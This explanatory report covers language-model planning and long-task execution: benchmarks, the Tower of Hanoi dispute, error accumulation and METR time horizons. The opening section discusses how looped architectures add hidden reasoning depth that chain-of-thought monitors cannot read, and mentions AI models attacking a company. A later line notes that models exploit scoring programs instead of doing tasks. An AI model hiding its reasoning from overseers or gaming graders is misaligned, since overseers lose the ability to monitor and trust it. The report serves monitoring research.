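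depth = *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

| Model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| 80 layers, width 8,192, context 131,072 | 6,880 |
| Eight times the context | 7,120 |
| Twice the width | 7,200 |
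| Twice the layers, or the same layers run twice | 13,760 |
| The same layers run four times | 27,520 |
| 1,000 Coconut steps | 6,880,000 |

When a model writes out its reasoning, each token interrupts the hidden chain of computation, so the chain is never deeper than a single pass, however long the text becomes. The full-bandwidth transformer passes a vector forward alongside the readable tokens, so the chain continues from one token to the next.

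Saving memory can have the same effect. For every token, a transformer stores vectors that later tokens need for attention, and a looped model normally keeps a separate set for each loop. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last loop's set for the text it generates and still score 78.9% on school mathematics problems. The first loop on a new token can then use the last loop's results from earlier tokens, so information returns to the lower layers without going through the text. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a similar form of sharing, proposed by Geiping and colleagues, would make depth grow with the number of tokens, and the same reasoning applies to Ouro's.

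Depth figures are comparable only if they come from the same method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, at no more than 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for the same model, mainly because they allow more computation in a single operation. Their count can also include trivial computation. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, a routine for rescaling 16 numbers runs twice in each of 61 layers and adds 100 operations each time, or 12,200 in total. Removing the routine would reduce the depth by only 25%, because other computations run in parallel.

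Even so, no open-weight model in the study that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly. It has increased roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so doubling depth takes about 16 times as many parameters per token. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double only every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers spend it in the usual way. Developers have instead increased serial computation by having models write more.

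Sheffield and colleagues' measure counts tokens as readable if the model first learned their meaning from human text, even if later training has garbled its chains of thought. Developers can therefore calculate depth before they train a model, but a shallow model can still write reasoning that nobody can follow.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post published the next day, the report compared the design to Geiping and colleagues' design.

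Looping is attractive because it can save computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, writes that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but he doesn't name the studies. *SMELT* (2026) compares the two designs at about the same size and amount of computation, and estimates a much smaller saving of 6.8% to 18% in training.

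Several safety researchers objected. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, worried that other companies would go further even if OpenAI didn't.

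Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the computational depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that reading chains of thought was becoming less reliable for reasons unrelated to architecture. If his figure is right, Astra performs far fewer hidden steps than the millions that a long Coconut chain allows. According to the post, a 32-layer model looped twice is also no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model.

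Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, was not fully reassured. He noted that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now and could easily raise it later. The published experiments suggest that how easily the number can be raised depends on how the model was trained. Ouro gets worse beyond the number of loops it trained with, while Geiping and colleagues trained their model to work with many loop counts.

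Geoffrey Irving, also a safety researcher, questioned whether such a limit is much use. Experts in circuit complexity had told him that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low. The post mentions a tentative estimate that supports his doubt. In experiments on open models, having 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without written reasoning. At that rate, a model with twice the depth could do tasks about six times as long. Its author isn't confident in the number and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

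Much of what people have said about Astra's design remains unconfirmed.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement, without technical details |
| Astra uses looped layers | The Information's report, which Pachocki's statement neither confirms nor denies |
| OpenAI limits looping to keep the reasoning readable | The Information's report; Kahn attributes the same claim to OpenAI researchers |
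| Astra uses three or four loops | A guess in the post |
| Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models | OpenAI's system card for Astra; the cause is unclear |

Pachocki's comparison is also hard to quantify because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced and still fit his description.

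## Producing a complete plan in advance

The simplest way to test planning is to give the model the complete rules, the starting state and the goal, and have it write down every action in advance. Nobody interferes, and nothing else can upset the plan. Such tests leave out much of strategic reasoning, but a program can check the answers exactly.

### How a program checks a plan

Researchers usually state these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain it with a delivery problem. A domain file describes the types of object, the possible relations between them and the available actions. For example, the action "drive" requires a truck to be in one city and a road to connect that city to another. After the action, the truck is in the second city and no longer in the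 first. A task file then lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal, such as getting a package from Paris to London.

A validator is a program that checks a plan against the two files. It starts with the facts in the initial state and goes through the actions in order. If an action's preconditions are not among the current facts, it rejects the plan. Otherwise, it updates the facts according to the action's effects. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds. In the three-block puzzle, where C starts on A, a validator would accept B onto C as a first move. If the next move were A onto B, it would reject the plan, because C is still on top of A.

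A valid plan doesn't show how the model found it, so researchers also vary the wording and the size of the problems.

### PlanBench and the effect of unfamiliar words

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam et al., 2022) uses formal planning problems because everyday tasks make it hard to distinguish planning from recalling common knowledge. One part has 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 actions. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, contains the same problems but gives the actions and relations unrelated names.

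*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared standard models with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each solved without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model or program | Familiar names | Unrelated names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
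| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 |

The standard models evidently relied on the familiar words, since only the words had changed. But vocabulary was not the only obstacle. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems even when the prompt explained what each unrelated name stood for, which would have let it translate them back into ordinary blocks.

The reasoning model did much better, but it also lost nearly half its score when the names changed. With names made of random characters and a different prompt format, it solved 37.3% of the problems. The pattern was similar for delivery problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview solved 94% of 200 with ordinary names and 52% with disguised ones.

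o1-preview did worse when problems required longer plans. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which took at least 20 actions, it solved only 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 actions. Part of this decline may have come from a limit on the preview version's reasoning, which Valmeekam and colleagues suspected because the amount of reasoning levelled off as plans got longer.

The model was also given 100 problems with contradictory goals. It recognised 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. With random names, it recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. These errors make it unreliable for judging whether a strategy is worth attempting.

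The gain was also expensive. Running o1-preview on a hundred problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer and made no mistakes.

### Frontier models against specialised planners

Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems. They created 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including blocks problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had one attempt per task and no tools. VAL, a standard validator, checked their plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task. They included LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which had won one track of the competition.

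The table gives the number of tasks solved. The last column shows Gemini 3.1 Pro's results after the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, a change that does not affect a conventional planner.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
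| Painting floor tiles | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting and using spanners | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks overall. GPT-5 solved more in the sandwich and spanner domains (83 to 33), while LAMA solved more in the other six (171 to 122). Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well when the same pattern of actions repeats. In the spanner domain, for instance, an agent can collect every spanner on the way to the gate and then tighten the nuts.

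Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead is similarly uneven. It solved 45 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in four domains and 34 fewer in the other four, so a different selection of domains could have put Scorpion Maidu ahead. Language models have still improved greatly since GPT-3.5, which solved none of the 360 tasks, and GPT-4.1, which solved 20.

Random names hurt the newer models less than the older ones. GPT-5 fell from 205 solved tasks to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure. This recognition doesn't seem to explain the small drop, because Gemini lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the other four.

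Some of the plans were very long, including a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 produced for the lift. However, a lift can carry its passengers one at a time, so a plan can be long without being hard to find. In the blocks problems, Gemini often used the simple method that Gupta and Nau describe, putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This method requires careful state tracking over hundreds of actions but very little look-ahead.

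Conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan, according to Corrêa and colleagues. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) relates the blocks world to the path-star task, in which trained models chose the first step at random. In both tasks, the solver may have to follow a chain to its end before it can choose the first step. For example, if the goal is A on B and B on C, the solver has to work down to C, which must be placed first.

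The language models still need far more computing resources than the conventional planners. The planners ran on one processor core and usually finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, a few months before GPT-5 matched LAMA, researchers at Apple reached a far more pessimistic conclusion. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, each at increasing sizes. Standard models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones.

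The best-known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the upper *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2^*n* − 1.

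"The Illusion of Thinking" tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude was almost always right with 5 discs, which take 31 moves, but the models began to fail at 7 or 8. They also wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of failure, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help. The paper interprets these results as a sign of fundamental limits on the models' reasoning.

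Lawsen (2025) objected that the models were running out of tokens. The limit for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 was about 64,000 tokens. The estimates in the table assume ten tokens per move, as Lawsen does. Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

| Discs | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
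| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The objection is correct for 13 discs or more, and the revised Apple paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12. But it can't explain failures with 8 discs, where the whole list of moves takes up about 4% of the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Yet the Apple researchers found that the first mistake with 8 discs usually came around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which repeated the test with up to 8 discs, found no answers that had been cut off.

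Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so no answer was long. The model still began to struggle at around 8 discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only 4 discs. The copies rarely broke the rules but often moved discs back and forth without finishing.

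Lawsen's second objection was decisive. In the River Crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The Apple researchers included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which are impossible to solve, and counted every answer to them as a failure. They have since removed these cases, but maintain that their finding still holds because the models failed with as few as three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

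Not all reasoning models failed at three pairs, however. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable puzzles for a two-person boat, including the one with three pairs. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The larger puzzle is not much harder, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this routine moves everyone across in 197 crossings and keeps them with their own agents. Gemini had the most difficulty with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, where this routine is impossible.

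Size is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen also argued. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) proposes judging difficulty by how quickly the solution grows, how many actions are available at each step, and how local the effects of a move are. The Apple researchers also told models to find the shortest solution to the blocks problems, although their checker accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions may have been solving a harder problem than the one they scored.

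Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could apply it thousands of times without losing track of the discs. The program is also so well known that the models may have remembered it, which is why the Apple researchers had excluded programs.

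The evidence supports the narrower finding that reasoning models from early 2025 made real mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi well before they reached their token limits. That isn't enough to show a general limit on planning, especially now that newer models have produced valid plans of several hundred steps in other domains.

Newer models still show these failures. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They report that performance fell sharply on each puzzle beyond a certain size. They argue that genuine reasoning should fail gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests pattern matching. But each disc added to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate would likely produce a sudden collapse.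 A solver that makes one mistake per thousand moves would succeed 77% of the time with 8 discs, 36% with 10, and 2% with 12.

### One box in a corridor

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes this difficulty to isolate the effect of plan length. Its puzzles are straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The only correct plan is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal.

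Monti and colleagues used corridor lengths from 5 to 100 in steps of 5, with each map in four orientations. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B tried each map eight times. An answer counted only if it matched the correct list of moves exactly. Accuracy was fairly good on short corridors, fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and was close to zero on the longest corridors. Unlike the Apple researchers, Monti and colleagues found that the models wrote more as the puzzles got longer. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

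Monti and colleagues interpret the decline as a fundamental constraint on planning ahead, and suggest that the architecture may be the cause. Their own discussion points to a simpler explanation, because they call counting the main source of error. In a corridor of ten squares, the player starts on square 1 and has to finish on square 9, next to the box on square 10. The answer is eight moves to the right wherever the box starts, so the task requires only counting the squares correctly.

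Several of the paper's results fit this explanation. The models did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, although the plans are the same length. A vertical corridor takes up many short lines of text, which may make its squares harder to count. Some plans appeared to move the player through the box and onto the goal. The paper treats this as a failure to respect the rules, but in a corridor, a plan with one move too many does the same thing.

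In the most informative experiment, researchers paired GPT-5-mini with a conventional planner. They supplied a correct PDDL domain file, the model wrote the task file, and the planner found the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly. The model made syntax errors in 7 of 320 runs. Much more often, it wrote a valid task file that described the wrong corridor, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle. Since the planner did all the planning, the remaining errors must have come from how the model read the map.

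State tracking may still be part of the problem. Miscounting doesn't explain why models went round in circles, and a model that loses its place in its own reasoning could also lose count. Labelling every square with a number would help to separate miscounting from poor state tracking, and Monti and colleagues suggest something similar for future work.

Neither explanation implies an architectural limit at 25 moves. The experiment didn't compare models of different depths, and in theory even a transformer with a fixed number of layers can count. GPT-5-mini also did unexpectedly well at length 50. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, which used PDDL files instead of drawn maps, frontier models produced valid plans many times longer than 25 steps.

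### Adding a checker or a planner

The GPT-5-mini experiment divided the work between a language model and a conventional program. There are several ways to divide it, each with a different weakness.

| Arrangement | What the model writes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model works alone | The plan | The plan is invalid |
| A checker tests the model's plans | New plans until one passes | No plan passes in time |
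| A planner solves the problem | The problem in PDDL | The plan solves the wrong problem |
| A planner searches with the model's guidance | A program that rates states | The search is slow |

Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues call the second arrangement LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, and a validator either accepts it or reports an error, for example that A is not clear at the second step. After an error, the model tries again. Every plan the system returns is valid under the stated rules, but the system may stop without finding one.

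Valmeekam and colleagues report that this approach reached 82% in earlier tests on some of the *PlanBench* blocks problems and 70% on deliveries. Monti and colleagues cite results in which o1-preview's accuracy on ordinary Sokoban puzzles rose from 10–12% to about 43%. Some of this gain may come from having several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one valid plan 98.7% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again.

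In the third arrangement, the model only translates a description into PDDL. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend this because it is much cheaper than using a reasoning model, and standard models are good at converting one format into another. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 models and found that some could write missing actions for a domain and might help to write problems. But if the translation leaves out a wall or a deadline, the planner won't account for it, and the plan will still pass the validator. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore checks whether a planner can read and solve the translated problem, and also compares the translation and the resulting plans with the intended ones.

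A model can also write a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A planner uses it to decide which states to examine first. In the blocks world, a simple heuristic counts the blocks that are not yet in their final places. In an earlier paper, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write heuristics as Python code. The planner still applies the rules to every action, so a poor heuristic can waste time but can't make a plan invalid. The model also has to write the code only once for each domain, and the planner can reuse it on any number of tasks.

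## Carrying out a plan over many steps

A language model with a correct plan can still fail to carry it out, because it has some chance of error at every step.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*, so the longest task it can complete with success rate *s* has *n* = ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

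| Errors per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138, even though the improvement looks negligible. Under the formula's assumptions, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time is always about a third of the length it completes half the time.

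Real errors are often correlated, however. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on the familiar half of its tasks and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%. If its errors were independent, it would complete 50% of 69-step tasks and only 0.1% of 693-step tasks. Instead, it completes 62% of the shorter tasks and 50% of the longer ones, because it always completes the familiar ones.

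A model can also recover from mistakes. If it gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the plan length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. It can only repair mistakes that can be undone. For example, it can put a misplaced block back on the table, but it can't get a Sokoban box out of a corner.

### Testing execution without planning

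Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model has nothing to plan. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the model receives "apple" (12), then "river" (−30), then "table" (45), the correct totals are 12, −18 and 27.

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were told to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result. The first turn is a little easier than the others because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number.

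Larger models lasted for many more turns. The prompt supplies everything the task requires, so knowing more facts can't explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain several internal circuits that do the same job, so one can make up for another's error.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes, the growing length of the text and the growing number of the model's own errors in it. To separate their effects, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

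When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. However, both large and small models became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A wrong sum is a more likely continuation of the text when it follows a series of wrong sums.

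Self-conditioning mainly makes it harder for a model to recover from a mistake, because the model becomes less reliable after making one. It can't explain the first mistake, since there are no earlier ones for the model to imitate.

Qwen3 models that reason in writing did not show the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely text. Another is that these models did not refer to their earlier answers when they reasoned, so they presumably added up all the words again. Asking an ordinary model to write a chain of thought or check its answers did not solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the prompt helped.

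In a separate test, the models received many words at once and had to give the total. Without written reasoning, no model could handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. The table shows the results for four reasoning models from 2025 and the constant error rate that would produce them.

| Model | Words added at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
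| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These differences are large for such a simple task. But numbers can be added in any order, so a high score does not show that a model can follow thousands of steps that each depend on the one before. Sinha and colleagues also note that real tasks offer many possible actions and often have several correct plans.

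### A million moves without a mistake

A model that makes occasional mistakes can still carry out a very long plan if something corrects them along the way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Tower of Hanoi, where reasoning models had failed with about eight discs. Their system, MAKER, solved it with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not produce long reasoning.

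MAKER gives the model a new prompt for each move. The prompt contains the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move, but no other history. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position. The software runs the same prompt repeatedly until one answer has three more votes than any other, then puts the new position from that answer into the prompt for the next move.

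If the correct answer has probability *p* and there is only one competing answer, the correct answer is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). The table shows the resulting chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

| Votes ahead needed | 1% errors per answer | 0.1% errors per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
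| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting at each step.

The method depends on dividing the task into very small steps. If the model wrote 1,000 moves at a time and made errors on 1% of them, only about one answer in 23,000 would be completely correct, and the votes would be scattered among thousands of different wrong answers. This may partly explain why majority voting helped only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' tests, where the votes were on the total of many numbers.

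Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same error. On a few moves, the model erred far more often than usual for no apparent reason, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Meyerson and colleagues found that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discards answers that reach 750 tokens or have the wrong format, which removed some of the repeated errors.

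MAKER shows that a cheap model can carry out a very long plan when the plan divides into small steps. It is not evidence that the model can make such a plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. In this puzzle, the strategy and the current position determine the next move. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and left what they call "insights" for later work. In a preliminary experiment, though, models divided up large multiplications themselves, with promising results.

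It is also harder to choose a plan by vote. If 40% of the answers recommend the right plan and 60% recommend the same wrong one, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of choosing the right plan to 23%. If several plans are equally good, they may split the vote. When there is an opponent, the current position may not contain enough information to choose well, because the opponent's earlier behaviour can help predict what they will do next.

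*LEAD* (2026), which also tests isolated steps on the Tower of Hanoi, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck". A model that sees only the current position can't copy earlier mistakes, but it also can't detect them. If a wrong position passes the vote, every later call treats it as correct.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Most projects can't be divided into equal steps, so counting steps is a poor way to compare them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person.

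METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, with access to tools, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the person's.

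METR calls a task long only if it can't easily be split up. Debugging a complex system is a good example, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as one long task, because they can be solved separately.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon is only 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is almost 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas it would be about three times as long if the error rate were constant.

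Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which explains much of this gap. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a second attempt at a failed task is likely to succeed.

METR's fitted curve falls more slowly than *p*^*n*. It is based on the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of the length divides the odds of success by the same factor. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two horizons imply a factor of about 1.5. The curve therefore predicts a 40% success rate at 9 hours 38 minutes, twice the 50% horizon, while a constant error rate would give 25%.

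Because the curve is so flat, small scoring decisions can change the horizon considerably. Models sometimes exploit the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR's staff look for such runs and may change their scores. Suppose a model seems to succeed on half of the tasks of a certain length, but a fifth of these successes involve cheating. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, the success rate drops from 50% to 40%. If the odds of success fall by the same proportion at every length, the model's 50% horizon halves.

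### Where the time horizon stands

Sinha and colleagues cite METR's original finding that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months.

By early 2026, the best models were approaching the limits of the test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its ability ended. According to METR (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

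METR published a larger set of tests in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. The update includes more open-ended and much longer tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

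This weakness matters for strategic reasoning because a strategist often has to decide whether to continue a course of action before seeing any results. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and is harder to apply to such decisions.

Results from actual work are also lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help.

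| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Here too, success falls more slowly with task length than it would at a constant error rate, where doubling the length would cut success from 46% to 21%. The type of work mattered at least as much as the length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. These figures are OpenAI's estimates for its own products.

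Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such company data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His corresponding estimates from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. The rest is harder to dismiss, although his comparison combines different models, tasks and methods of estimating time.

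Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out other differences that METR itself acknowledges. METR's tasks don't involve other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR expects that cooperating or competing with other agents would make tasks harder. A long time horizon is therefore evidence that a model can complete long technical projects, but very weak evidence of how well it would cope with an opponent.

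### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) includes some of what METR's tasks leave out. A model runs a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Each part of the job is very simple, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the model keeps acting consistently. Backlund and Petersson found that performance often deteriorated over time.

Mistakes in such a test have lasting effects. Suppose the model orders drinks on Monday for delivery on Thursday. If it loses track of the order on Wednesday and places another, it spends the money it needed for snacks and ends up with twice as many drinks as it can sell. Each decision was easy, and the model may have had the knowledge to run the machine, but it failed to track the state of the business, which includes orders that haven't arrived yet.

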